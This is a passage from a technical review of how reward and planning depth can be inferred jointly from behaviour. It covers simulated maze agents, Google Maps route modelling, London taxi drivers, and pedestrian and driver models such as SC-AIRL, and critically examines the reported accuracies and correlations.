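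### From discount factors to search depth

In the toy domain, differences in planning depth can also closely resemble differences in discounting. The table gives the value of each route to planners that look one, two or three steps ahead and use neither discounting nor an evaluation function.

| Route | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the end | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| Through the state worth 6 | 5.4 | 15.4 | 15.9 |
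| Through the state worth 7 | 4.2 | 14.0 | 16.3 |

Each planner prefers a different route, and their choices exactly match those of the three discounting experts. An observer could rank the agents by short-sightedness under either model but couldn't tell which model was right. Planners with depths above three also take the route through the 7, so that choice shows only that a planner's depth is at least three.

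Skalse and Abate point out that the earlier studies of ambiguous rewards they review, including Cao and colleagues', assume ordinary discounting. But one of Cao and colleagues' theorems, about an agent with a deadline, can be applied to search depth. An agent with three steps left has to plan three steps ahead, then two, then one, so watching it approach the deadline is like watching three planners with different depths and the same reward. Cao and colleagues prove that the agent's changing policy determines the reward up to a constant if the agent can reach every state and has enough different paths through them. The observer must also know the value of the final position, which for a depth-limited planner means knowing its evaluation function.

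Different planning depths help because they reveal different comparisons. The choices of a planner that looks one step ahead show how the immediate rewards of its actions compare. If a planner that looks two steps ahead chooses differently, the difference shows how the next states compare.

This argument requires known depths. If the depths are unknown, the observer can still try every combination. Three agents with depths of up to 20 have only 8,000 combinations, compared with about a million for three discount factors in steps of 0.01. If agents that share a reward act differently, that reward also cannot be one built from the logarithm of a policy, because such a reward makes planners of every depth act alike.

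Adding agents helps less if each one draws its budget from its own distribution, as in the L-IBM. Suppose that in the original two-exit layout one agent goes to blue 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent. If orange is worth 3, they use a budget of two for 79 and 46 percent of their choices, respectively. If orange is worth 6.8, the shares are 82 and 55 percent, and the fit is just as good. The second agent adds both an observed frequency and an unknown. It only rules out values of orange below about 1.4, because at those values even an agent that always looked four steps ahead would go to blue more than 40 percent of the time.

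### When the agents want different things

A model that wrongly assumes agents share a reward can fit their choices perfectly by representing a difference in taste as a difference in planning. Suppose two agents both look four steps ahead, but one values orange at 3 and the other at 0. A model in which both value orange at 3 can match their choices in the original layout by giving the second agent a budget of two. The error appears only in another layout, such as the one with both exits two steps away, where the model greatly overestimates how often the second agent goes to orange.

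Giving every agent its own reward removes this risk, but then observing one agent no longer helps to explain another. A compromise is to observe the same person under different time limits. People plan less deeply under time pressure, and what one person wants is more likely to stay the same across time limits than to be shared by someone else. This works only if time pressure doesn't change what the person wants, for example by making them value finishing quickly for its own sake.

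### Restricting the form of the reward

The observer can also limit which reward functions the model allows. One common restriction fixes the reward of one action in each state, which removes the one number per state that behaviour leaves undetermined. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) proves that, if the observer knows these rewards and the discount factor, behaviour uniquely determines all the other rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends the approach to other restrictions on the rewards in each state, such as fixing their weighted average.

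These results assume that the agent plans fully, and fixing one action's reward is not enough to test that assumption. In the chain with a prize of 10 at the end, suppose the observer knows that quitting always gives a reward of 1. A full planner that gets nothing for moving on will walk to the prize, but so will a one-step planner that gets 8.1 for leaving A and 9 for leaving B. Similarly, Abbring and colleagues prove that once one action's reward is fixed, each choice of discounts has exactly one set of rewards that fits the behaviour.

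Many modellers set the fixed action's value to zero. This does no harm if they only want to reproduce the observed behaviour, but Abbring and Daljord warn that the choice of value can change predictions about new circumstances. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), some quantities are the same under every reward that fits the observed behaviour, so a modeller can estimate those without choosing a value for the fixed action.

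A stronger restriction is to build the reward from a few features. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a simulated firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes on its own. Without a restriction, the rank of the equations was 552, below the 799 needed to determine the reward. When they required the reward to be a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the rank reached 803, the number needed in that case, and they recovered all three weights exactly. They again knew the discount factors. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) notes that when the discount factor is unknown, applied studies often assume a formula for the payoffs even if they also have variation that affects only the future.

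A model that omits a feature the agent cares about can distort the estimated budget. If a full planner gives up the orange star because it dislikes junctions, an observer whose model contains only the values of the two stars will attribute this to a limited search. To check, the observer could use a maze with many junctions but very short side passages, where the orange star is easy to find. An agent with a limited search would go to the orange star, while one that dislikes junctions would still go to the blue star.

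Even the right formula for the reward may not determine the discount factor if the observer is wrong about the noise. Abbring and Daljord cite work showing that a formula for the reward can determine it when the noise distribution is known. If the noise may depart from that distribution, a range of discount factors can fit the data, and with almost no restriction on the noise, every discount factor between 0 and 1 fits.

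## Route-finding in mazes and on road networks

A simple way to test a joint fit is to use simulated agents, because researchers set the true rewards and budgets and can compare them with the estimates. Jacob and colleagues did this in mazes before they applied the L-IBM to people.

### Five agents in a maze

The agents start at random positions in mazes with five exits and can move north, east, south or west. The observer knows the form of the agents' evaluation function, which ignores walls, but not how much they value each exit.

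The agents plan by truncated breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from the current position one move at a time and stops after β moves. The value of a first move a is the score of the best position the agent could then reach:

Q(a | s) = max V(s_β), over all paths of β moves that begin with a.

The agent chooses each move with probability proportional to exp(Q(a | s)). It compares only the neighbouring squares when its budget is one, but can follow a corridor around many bends when its budget is 20.

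The researchers generated walks from five agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and fitted several models to the walks. They then checked how often each model predicted an agent's next move in positions they had held back.

| Model | Next moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Search with a fixed depth of 0 | 5 percent |
| Search with a fixed depth of 20 | 16 percent |
| Boltzmann model with fitted noise | 20 percent |
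| L-IBM | 44 percent |

The L-IBM also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly. The Boltzmann model's noise level did not differ significantly between the agents, so it could not distinguish an agent that looked one move ahead from one that looked twenty.

The L-IBM's lead is large, but the other three methods all did worse than picking one of the four directions at random, which would be right 25 percent of the time. Jacob and colleagues do not explain why. The Boltzmann model's low score may be due as much to ignoring distance as to leaving out the budget. It values a first move by the best exit the agent could eventually reach, however long the route, so if the agent can turn around, every first move can have the same value. The search with a fixed depth of 20 is a fairer comparison, because it uses the right evaluation function and has the right depth for one of the five agents.

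### Why the budget is easier to recover than the reward

Randomness in the agents' own choices can explain some of the L-IBM's remaining mistakes. Jacob and colleagues overlook this when they suggest that, because the inferred budgets were so accurate, the mistakes came entirely from errors in the inferred exit values. Suppose an agent with a budget of one stands two moves from an orange exit worth 3 and two moves from a blue exit worth 2, in opposite directions. A step towards orange scores 2.95 and a step towards blue scores 2.00, so the agent steps towards orange only 72 percent of the time. Even an observer who knew all the true values could not predict this choice more reliably. The researchers report neither the inferred exit values nor the accuracy of a model given the true ones, so it is unclear how wrong the inferred values were.

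There is still good reason to expect the rewards to be harder to recover. Dead ends reveal an agent's budget almost regardless of what it wants. If an agent wants to reach the orange exit, it walks into a dead end beside the exit when it looks only a move or two ahead, but not when it can trace the whole route, whether orange is worth 3 or 5.

An exit's value can have almost no effect on behaviour. If the blue exit is two moves away and the orange exit is ten, lowering the orange exit's value from 3 to 1 changes the score of the agent's position by less than 0.003. A helper who sees only walks that stay near the blue exit therefore learns almost nothing about the orange exit's value, and could know how far ahead the agent looks without knowing which exit to guide it to.

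Jacob and colleagues describe these as ideal conditions, since they fitted the same model that generated the walks. With people, researchers would have to guess the evaluation function. For example, if someone who knew the maze avoided a dead end from memory, fitting the model would lead researchers to infer a deep search. Each simulated agent also kept the same budget throughout, so the experiment did not test whether the L-IBM can recover a mixture of budgets, the case in which budget and reward are easiest to confuse.

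### People searching for a hidden exit

In *Approximate planning in spatial search*, Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked people to find a hidden exit in a maze in as few steps as possible. Participants knew that the exit was equally likely to be under any of the black tiles. Each maze had several rooms of black tiles, and participants uncovered a whole room at once by bringing it into view. Because the instructions specified the reward, the researchers had to infer only how people planned.

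In one of their models, the cost of looking in a particular room next is

cost = s + p · e + γ · (1 − p) · (cost of the best room to try after that).

Here s is the number of steps to a point where the person can see into the room, p is the probability that the exit is in the room, and e is the average number of steps from that point to the exit. The discount factor γ stands in for a limited planning horizon, as it does in Huys and colleagues' average over random searches.

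Suppose a room with one black tile is two steps away and a room with three black tiles is four steps away in the opposite direction, so the rooms are six steps apart. Reaching the exit takes one more step once it is visible. The discounted expected number of steps is 2.25 + 5.25γ if the person tries the small room first and 4.75 + 1.75γ if they try the large room first. A person who plans fully (γ = 1) starts with the large room, because this takes 6.5 steps on average instead of 7.5. A person with γ below about 0.71 starts with the small room.

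Planners with a limited horizon best explained how people departed from the optimal route, but Kryven and colleagues could not rule out that people also misjudged numbers and probabilities. In this example, someone who plans fully but treats a 25 percent chance as 31 percent and a 75 percent chance as 58 percent would also start with the small room. So even when the reward is known, we cannot tell a short horizon from a distorted sense of probability by observing one choice.

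### Receding-horizon planning in Google Maps

On real roads, the observer also has to infer the reward. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* does this for a network of about 200 million states, each a road segment. At this scale, replanning after every change to the reward is very slow.

The researchers' method, receding-horizon inverse planning (RHIP), models a traveller who makes H partly random choices and then follows the single best route to the destination. One round of fitting has four steps:

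1. A shortest-path algorithm finds the value of the best route from every road segment to the destination, using the current estimate of the reward.
2. The method updates these values H times. Each update sets a segment's value to log Σ exp(reward of a turn + value of the next segment), where the sum runs over all possible turns.
3. The updated values give the probability of each turn for the first H steps, and the best route covers the rest of the trip.
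4. The method compares the roads that the simulated travellers use with those that real travellers used, and adjusts the reward to bring the two closer.

The second step takes much more computation than the shortest-path search, so H controls how much each round needs. Three values of H give classic methods. The table shows the best accuracy for each, measured as the percentage of real routes in nine cities that the model reproduced exactly. Two-wheelers are vehicles such as mopeds and scooters.

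| H | Method | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Maximum margin planning, which always takes the best route | 48.5 | 52.3 |
| 1 | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which makes one noisy choice and then takes the best route | 49.9 | 55.5 |
| 2, 10 or 100 | RHIP | 50.3 | 55.6 |
| Infinity | Maximum entropy, which makes noisy choices all the way | 50.1 | 54.9 |

In the researchers' comparison of horizons, H = 10 gave the highest accuracy and trained 70 percent faster than the standard maximum entropy method. But the gain in accuracy over the next-best method was only 0.23 percentage points for driving and 0.18 for two-wheelers. The researchers call both differences statistically significant, although the p-values of 0.051 and 0.122 miss the usual threshold of 0.05. (They note that their test is probably conservative, because it ignores the fact that all the methods faced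 the same routes.)

A finite horizon also prevents the method from failing when routes can go round in circles. Suppose a driver can circle either of two blocks and return to the same junction, with a penalty of 0.5 per lap. With an infinite horizon, each extra lap multiplies the total weight of the possible routes by 2 × e^(−0.5), or about 1.21, so the sum grows without limit and the method fails. With a finite horizon, the planner takes the best route after a finite number of noisy choices, which ends the circling.

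#### What the accuracy gains measure

The researchers trained their final model on 110 million trips and tested it on 10 million. Its reward function had 360 million parameters, and training took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor. They report that route accuracy rose by 15.9 percent for driving and 24.1 percent for two-wheelers.

These are relative gains over a baseline that takes the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the share of routes that matched exactly rose from 42.8 to 49.6 percent. For two-wheelers, worldwide data were not available, but in the nine cities the share rose from 44.8 to 55.6 percent. The penalties did not help there, since the fastest route without them matched 45.1 percent.

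Most of the improvement came from the reward function rather than the horizon. With a simple linear reward, RHIP matched 45.5 percent of driving routes in the nine cities, and the richest reward raised this to 50.3 percent. With that reward, changing the horizon H from 1 to its best value added only 0.4 percentage points.

The rich reward also captures more than travellers' preferences, because it includes a separate adjustment for every road segment. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled the error. An observer who read this reward as a preference would wrongly conclude that drivers in Nottingham especially like that segment.

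#### Why H is not a measure of foresight

The researchers chose H for speed and accuracy. Kim and colleagues therefore classify the method as one that fixes a single depth for all the observed behaviour.

A small example shows how H, the number of noisy choices, affects a simulated traveller who always considers the whole route and has the same information about the roads each time. At a junction, the left road leads to a single route with a total cost of 10. The right road leads to a second junction, where two routes each have a total cost of 10.3. With H = 0, the traveller always goes left. With H = 1, the probability of going left is 57 percent. With H = 2, it falls to 40 percent because the traveller now counts both routes on the right.

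The accuracy figures are also weak evidence of how travellers plan. In testing, the researchers predicted each trip as the single best route under the inferred reward, whatever value of H they had used in training. The comparison therefore shows which training horizon leads to the most useful reward.

Even the length of a step depends on a technical choice. To save memory, the researchers merged road segments that had only one way onward and split up complex junctions, which reduced the number of states in one test by about a third. Ten steps can therefore cover more road after compression than before. The average drive was 9.7 kilometres long and had about 100 road segments, so ten original segments cover roughly a kilometre. Treating a ten-step horizon as the limit of drivers' planning would implausibly imply that they cannot plan more than a kilometre ahead.

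The researchers suggest that H = 10 succeeds because people may consider all the routes within some horizon and use approximations beyond it. This is plausible, but their data are poorly suited to testing it. The trips came from people using the app's navigation mode, so many of the routes may reflect the app's planning rather than the traveller's. The researchers also removed trips that contained loops, which makes sense for recommending routes but discards cases in which a driver took a wrong turn and had to come back. Those cases could be among the best evidence of limited planning.

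### What a study of real travellers would need

A study of how far ahead travellers plan would have to observe people who choose their own routes to destinations the researchers know. It would also need situations in which short-sighted and far-sighted travellers with the same preferences behave differently.

Road closures could provide such situations. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025) tested the idea in a traffic simulator in *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning*. Drivers could take a short main road or switch to a longer but faster highway at any of ten junctions. The researchers closed the main road at the tenth junction. The best response was to switch at the first junction and spend as long as possible on the highway. The largest change, excluding the tenth junction where drivers had no choice, was at the ninth. The share of drivers who stayed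 on the main road there fell by 25 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the traffic as a whole responded short-sightedly.

The same design could work with real drivers, but the researchers would have to record when each driver learned of the closure. A driver who plans ten junctions ahead but hears of the closure only one junction before it will switch routes as late as a driver who plans only one junction ahead. The researchers would also have to analyse drivers individually, because the simulation measured only the combined behaviour of many.

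Drivers may also take detours because they misjudge travel times. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) describes a trip on which the fastest route took 11.5 minutes, but one traveller chose a 13.6-minute route and another chose a 12.6-minute route. In the paper's model, both travellers chose these routes because they misjudged the travel time on particular road segments. A model in which these beliefs can be adjusted freely may fit detours without a limit on planning depth, so a study of depth should ask drivers how long they expect each road to take.

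The closest precedent for estimating foresight from real routes uses a discount factor. *A discounted recursive logit model for dynamic gridlock network analysis* (2017) estimates one from taxi trips in Tokyo on two days in March 2011, an ordinary Friday and the Friday of the Great East Japan Earthquake. The estimate was lower in the gridlock after the earthquake, so drivers gave less weight to distant roads. Oyama (2018), in *A Markovian route choice analysis for trajectory-based urban planning*, reports hourly estimates of the discount factor alongside parameters for travel time and right turns, and so estimates foresight and preferences jointly.

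But the earthquake also left drivers with little information about distant roads, and it can be sensible to give less weight to a road that may turn out to be blocked. A lower discount factor could therefore reflect uncertainty as well as shorter planning. A stronger test would vary the difficulty of planning while keeping drivers' information the same.

Recent research on London taxi drivers raises a more basic problem, that people may not plan street by street. In *London taxi drivers exploit neighbourhood boundaries for hierarchical route planning*, Griesbauer, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues (2025) asked 43 drivers to name every street on a route from memory and timed the 3,398 pauses between streets. Each remaining street lengthened the pause by only about 1 percent, much less than expected if drivers were searching street by street. Drivers were also quicker to name streets on the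 boundaries between neighbourhoods. The researchers conclude that drivers mainly plan hierarchically, choosing a sequence of areas first and the streets within them later.

Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer and Brunec (2025), in *Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning*, similarly report that drivers make certain important decisions early in planning. According to University of York's *London cabbies’ planning strategies could help inform future of AI* (2025), they deal with the most difficult areas first and then fill in the rest. A driver might decide where to cross the river before choosing the next turn. A single planning depth counted in streets cannot describe this, because the driver has planned one point twenty streets ahead and perhaps nothing in between.

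These drivers were experts recalling routes aloud, so other people may plan differently on an actual journey. Neither study of the taxi drivers jointly estimates what they want and how far ahead they plan. To do that, a model would need a budget that counts decisions about areas as well as streets, and would have to predict the routes the same people choose when a closure or a new destination forces them to replan.

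## Pedestrians and drivers whose depth changes with the situation

Someone crossing a road or merging into traffic has to decide several times a second, and may look further ahead at some moments than at others. Some models of this behaviour set one limit on how far ahead a person looks during a whole encounter, while others let the limit change at every step.

### Drivers who reason about each other

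*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) studies pairs of drivers where one has to merge into the other's lane. Each driver's budget is the number of rounds of reasoning they do about the other driver. A level-0 driver treats the other car as a stationary object. A level-1 driver expects the other to act like a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver expects a level-1 driver, and so on. At each level above 0, better actions are exponentially more likely, as in the Boltzmann model.

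The method assumes each driver has one level for the whole encounter and infers it with Bayes' rule, starting with all levels equally likely. The reward is a weighted sum of progress, comfort and safety. The method estimates the levels under the current weights, adjusts the weights to make the observed actions more probable, and repeats.

The researchers fitted the model to 30 real merges and tested it on 15 others. It reproduced the drivers' decisions about whether to yield 93 percent of the time. The figure was 73 percent for a model that put every driver at level 1 and 60 percent for one that assigned a leader and a follower in advance. If each merge involves two decisions, these figures correspond to 28, 22 and 18 out of 30, a sample too small to give the exact gaps much weight.

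The assumed level also changed the inferred reward. When the model inferred each driver's level, the merging driver's weights balanced progress, comfort and safety, while the driver with right of way cared mostly about progress and comfort. When the model assumed everyone was at level 1, both drivers seemed to care mostly about safety and comfort. Tian and colleagues find the first result more plausible because drivers with right of way tend to leave safety to the other driver, but nobody knows these drivers' true weights.

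They acknowledge that keeping each driver's level constant is a limitation. In the traffic data, drivers sometimes seemed to compete for the higher level in the first moments of an encounter.

### One reward and several depths

Kim and colleagues remove this limitation in their model, state-conditional adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (SC-AIRL), though their budget counts steps ahead instead of levels. For each person, the model has one reward function and one policy for each planning depth. A small neural network, the router, sets how much weight each depth gets in each state. The probability of an action is the weighted average

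P(a | s) = Σ_h p(h | s) · π_h(a | s),

where π_h is the policy with depth h and p(h | s) is the weight the router gives it in state s. The L-IBM averages over budgets in the same way, but its weights do not depend on the state. Suppose that when a car is close, a shallow policy waits with probability 0.4 and a deep one with probability 0.2. If the router gives the shallow policy 75 percent of the weight there, the model predicts that the person will wait 35 percent of the time.

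The researchers tested the model on two computer tasks. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads by moving in four directions or waiting. They scored points for progress and speed, and lost 100, 500 or 1,000 points in a collision, depending on the colour of the car. The model allowed planning depths of 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. Two or three steps forward cover about one lane.

The other task comes from *Bridging the Gap Between Self-Report and Behavioral Laboratory Measures* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2024), in which 47 people drove along a simulated three-lane highway as fast as they could without crashing. The researchers set the possible planning depths in advance at 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds, so they could not have found that a driver looks one second ahead, or ten.

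To learn the reward, SC-AIRL builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It pits simulated agents against a classifier that has to tell their moves from the person's. One round of training works like this:

1. Each of the four policies plays the task.
2. The classifier compares their moves with the person's. It counts a move as human if the move's reward is high relative to how often the policies choose it, so improving the classifier means adjusting the reward.
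3. Each policy learns from the new reward. The policy with depth h credits an action with the rewards of the next h steps and relies on its own evaluation function for everything later.

Training weights all four policies equally and lasts 20,000 rounds for each pedestrian and 3,000 for each driver. The researchers then freeze the reward and the policies and fit the router to the person's moves.

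Each policy is a neural network that chooses an action directly from the current state, without searching ahead. The depth therefore describes how far ahead rewards counted during training, and it only indirectly measures how far a person looks ahead before moving.

### What makes one depth differ from another

Standard AIRL learns a shaping term alongside the reward to absorb long-term values that would otherwise end up in the reward. Kim and colleagues fix this term at zero because it would give even the shallowest policy a learned estimate of what lies beyond its planning depth. In SC-AIRL, that estimate comes from each policy's own evaluation function.

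This choice has a drawback. Fu and colleagues show that without the shaping term, if the simulated agents match the person perfectly, each action's reward becomes the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it. Under such a reward, agents act the same however far ahead they plan. Fu and colleagues guarantee recovering the true reward, up to a constant, only when the shaping term is included, the reward depends only on the state, and the environment has no randomness.

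In practice, the learned rewards did not simply copy people's choices. Kim and colleagues divided the pedestrians' situations into ten types by position and distance to the nearest car. The reward favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten, although people waited more often than they moved forward in six of them. Matching people's choices therefore still required some planning.

Exact evaluation functions would also make every depth equivalent. A policy computes an action's advantage by adding up surprises over the next h steps, where each surprise is the reward just received plus the change in the estimated value of the situation. If the estimates are exact, surprises after the first average out to zero, so counting more of them makes no difference.

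Suppose a pedestrian's situation is worth 10, and stepping off the pavement leads to a reward of 12 five time steps later, with no discounting. An exact evaluation function rises from 10 to 12 as soon as the pedestrian steps off, so a policy of any depth credits stepping off with a gain of 2. If the evaluation function stays at 10 until the reward arrives, a policy with a depth of two or three credits stepping off with no gain, while one with a depth of ten credits it with 2. The difference between depths therefore depends on the error in the learned evaluation functions, which depends more on network size and training length than on the person.

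During training, the researchers also supplement the inferred reward with the task's own rewards for how an episode ends. Pedestrians get up to 100 for reaching the far side, lose up to 100 in a collision, and lose 10 if time runs out. Drivers lose 50 in a crash. This is a reasonable shortcut, since few people want to crash and standard AIRL received the same added rewards. But it means the researchers supplied part of the model's account of what people want.

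### Predicting the next move

The researchers held back some episodes and measured how often each model's most likely action was the one the person took.

| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9 percent | 62.9 percent |
| One fixed depth (5 steps for pedestrians, 12 for drivers) | 61.0 percent | 65.4 percent |
| Depth weights that stay the same within an episode | 61.7 percent | 67.5 percent |
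| SC-AIRL | 64.7 percent | 71.8 percent |
| Plain imitation | 68.9 percent | 79.4 percent |

Plain imitation trains a network to predict the action directly from the state, without a reward or a planner. Inferring a reward and a depth loses some accuracy by comparison. Drivers did nothing in 79.4 percent of the held-out steps, so a model that always predicted "do nothing" would tie with plain imitation and beat SC-AIRL on the driver data.

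SC-AIRL looks even weaker when judged by the probabilities it assigns. For pedestrians, its average log-probability for the action taken was −1.58 (closer to zero is better), barely better than the −1.61 from treating the five actions as equally likely. Plain imitation scored −0.95. Standard AIRL scored −15.7 because it assigned almost no probability to many moves people made, and SC-AIRL corrects most of this overconfidence.

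Much of the router's advantage over standard AIRL remains when depth does not vary with the state. In one training run on the drivers, standard AIRL predicted 62.4 percent of actions correctly, and a single depth of 12 predicted 65.1 percent. Averaging the four policies with equal weights raised this to 68.8 percent, and the best weights that stayed the same in every state raised it to 69.4 percent. The router reached 72.0 percent, so letting the weights vary with the state added 2.6 of the 9.6 points gained over standard AIRL.

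The per-episode control makes the router look more useful than this. For that control, Kim and colleagues used the router's weights for the first state of an episode throughout the episode, rather than fitting weights to the whole episode. For the drivers, these fixed weights worked less well than equal weights.

Limiting the depth did bring the simulated pedestrians' failure rate closer to people's. In the held-back episodes, people reached the far side 52 percent of the time. When the models played those episodes, standard AIRL succeeded 27 percentage points more often than people, and SC-AIRL only 8 points more often. Standard AIRL also waited 15.5 points less often than people, compared with 5 points less often for SC-AIRL. But a fixed depth of five had already reduced the gap in success to 10 points, so this too is better evidence for limited depth than for a depth that changes with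 the state.

### Fitting the weights after the reward

The researchers also tried training the router together with the reward and the policies. With two kinds of router, this joint version predicted 72.6 and 71.9 percent of the pedestrians' moves, while the staged version predicted 76.8 and 76.7 percent. They attribute the difference to the router's continual changes, which shift the signal the policies learn from. They see a parallel in *IDIL* (2024), a method that infers a demonstrator's changing intentions. IDIL learns the policy and the way intentions change as separate objectives, and Kim and colleagues report that its joint variant also did worse.

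The comparison does not show that staged training predicts new behaviour better, though, because both versions were scored on the episodes used to fit them. The staged router had 10,000 steps of fitting, while the joint one had only about 1,000 updates. This favours the staged router, since longer fitting improves accuracy on familiar episodes but can reduce it on new ones. On held-back episodes, a staged router with 10,000 steps was right 63.9 percent of the time, slightly less often than one with 500.

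Staging also brings back the problem from the two-exit example, where a reward fitted under the wrong budget stayed wrong. The first stage of SC-AIRL assumes that all four depths are equally common in every state. If the router later infers that a person nearly always uses the shallowest depth near cars, the reward does not change.

### What a change of depth looks like

For pedestrians on the road beside a car, the shallow policies, with depths of two and three, waited 35 to 42 percent of the time and moved back or sideways about 5 percent of the time. The deep policies, with depths of five and ten, waited 22 to 25 percent of the time and moved back or sideways 16 to 23 percent. People looked more like the shallow policies, waiting 36 percent of the time and moving back or sideways 7 percent. Their average inferred depth was 0.4 steps lower when they were on the road beside a car than when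 they were off the road.

Among drivers, depth changed in the opposite direction. It averaged 0.7 steps higher (0.14 seconds, at 0.2 seconds a step) close behind another car than with no car in sight ahead. Deeper policies braked more and accelerated less.

A low estimated depth near a car may mean little more than that a pedestrian waits instead of stepping aside, and slow reactions could have the same effect. When Lee and colleagues fitted standard AIRL to the drivers, the drivers were inactive more often than the fitted agents. They suggested that fatigue or inattention might explain this, and cited work that attributes a similar gap in video games to the effort of acting and limits on response speed. SC-AIRL does not model any of these separately, so its router may represent them as differences in depth. Kim and colleagues add that if people choose more randomly near vehicles, the estimated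 depth can change while the real depth stays the same.

### Recovering and repeating the estimates

The researchers summarize each person's depth with two measures. The depth shift is the average depth near a vehicle minus the average depth away from one. Depth variability is the mutual information between state and depth, which measures how much an observer can learn about the depth from the situation. It is zero if a person uses the same mix of depths everywhere, and 0.69 if they always use one depth in half of their situations and another in the rest.

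To test parameter recovery, they used the fitted policies and routers to simulate people, fitted new routers to the simulated moves, and checked whether the new estimates ranked people in the same order as the original ones. They also repeated the whole training from different random starting points and compared the rankings from each run. In these comparisons, a correlation of 1 means that two rankings have the same order.

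| Measure | Recovery, pedestrians | Agreement between runs, pedestrians | Recovery, drivers | Agreement between runs, drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth shift | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Depth variability | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The fitting recovered the depth shift well, but its estimates of variability had a large upward bias. When the simulated pedestrians used the same mix of depths in every state, their true variability was zero, yet the typical estimate was 0.25. The typical value for pedestrians whose depth did vary was 0.43, so an estimate of that size could be mostly an artefact of the fitting.

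The router recovers the drivers' depth shift well from simulated moves, but agreement between training runs was only 0.17 to 0.28, depending on how long the researchers fitted the router. The recovery test kept the policies fixed, while each new training run learns its own reward and policies, so the instability probably comes from learning those before the router is fitted. A driver may seem to look much further ahead near other cars in one run but show no such change in the next. Averaging three runs helps, but a helper should not rely on this estimate for an individual driver.

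The recovery test keeps the policies fixed, so it shows only that an observer who already has the right policy for each depth can work out when a person uses each one. It doesn't test whether reward and depth can be estimated together. A full test would simulate people with known rewards and depths who plan by an independent method, then fit the reward, the policies and the router from scratch.

### Anxiety and impulsivity

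If the inferred depth captures something about a person, it might be related to traits measured in other ways. Kim and colleagues compared it with questionnaires on anxiety and motor impulsivity, the tendency to act without thinking. They repeated each comparison after controlling for people's scores in the task.

| Comparison | Correlation | With task score controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, depth variability and anxiety | −0.295 (p = 0.033) | −0.225 (p = 0.108) |
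| Pedestrians, depth shift and impulsivity | −0.175 (p = 0.214) | −0.245 (p = 0.080) |
| Drivers, depth shift and impulsivity | +0.290 (p = 0.048) | +0.423 (p = 0.003) |

The correlation with anxiety depends heavily on how long the router is fitted. It is only −0.08 if fitting stops when the router's predictions stop improving on held-out data. It reaches −0.35 after 5,000 steps, but by then the router assigns much lower probabilities to people's moves in new episodes. The researchers chose 500 steps mainly because the depth measures then agreed best between training runs. In the simulations, the correlation was −0.24 even when depth did not vary with the state. Anxious people may therefore differ in which depths they use overall rather than in how much they adapt their depth to the state.

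Impulsivity's correlation with the change in depth has opposite signs in the two tasks. The researchers reconcile this by noting that pedestrians as a group became shallower near cars and drivers became deeper, so in both tasks the more impulsive people changed more in the usual direction. The drivers' result is the stronger one. Simulated drivers whose depth did not depend on the state produced controlled correlations of only −0.19 to +0.11. But when the researchers controlled for how risky and difficult each driver's situations were, instead of for the score, the correlation fell to +0.230 (p = 0.121), and with all of these controls together it was +0.442. Because the result depends this much on the controls, and on a measure with very low repeatability, it should be tested on a new group of drivers before anyone builds on it.

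Lee and colleagues had already linked impulsivity in the same 47 drivers to their rewards. Using standard AIRL, they inferred that more impulsive drivers placed a higher value on driving at top speed close behind another car. These drivers' inferred rewards also rose faster in the seconds before they changed lanes to overtake. Impulsivity in the same people is thus linked to what they want under one model and to how their foresight changes under the other. Both explanations could be true, but neither analysis tests one against the other.

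### Rewards learned with and without limited depth

SC-AIRL and standard AIRL inferred mostly similar rewards, even though wrongly assuming full planning can lead an observer to the wrong reward. Across states and actions, their rewards for the same person had an average correlation of 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Repeated runs of SC-AIRL had correlations of 0.80 for pedestrians and 0.87 for drivers, and repeated runs of standard AIRL had correlations of 0.85 and 0.83. For drivers, then, limiting the planning depth changed the reward about as little as retraining the same method.

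Among the pedestrians' ten types of situation, the rewards from standard AIRL and SC-AIRL differed most when the pedestrian was off the road and a car was very close. If people chose by immediate reward alone, they would step forward more often than wait by 20 percentage points under standard AIRL's reward and by 5 under SC-AIRL's. Bad advice from a helper could be dangerous in this situation.

The general agreement is weak evidence that either reward is correct, because both methods learn from the same moves, use reward networks of the same small size and add the same rewards for how an episode ends. Fu and colleagues' analysis suggests another reason, which is that the classifier in both methods pulls the reward, plus any shaping term, towards the logarithm of the person's own choice probabilities, whatever the depth of the simulated agents. Kim and colleagues interpret the agreement as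 consistency between the methods, not as a measure of the effect of limiting depth.

In the merges that Tian and colleagues studied, by contrast, changing the assumption about how drivers reason changed the estimated reward considerably. Their reward had only three weights for each driver, so assuming the wrong level of reasoning had to distort those weights or leave behaviour unexplained. A network that can assign a different reward to every action in every state can fit the behaviour much more easily even when the assumed level is wrong.

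Kim and colleagues propose testing the inferred depth by changing people's foresight directly, for example with time pressure. The test would be most informative if the researchers kept each person's reward fixed at the value inferred without time pressure. If they could then predict the new behaviour by changing only the depth weights, that would support the model's division between what people want and how far they look ahead.

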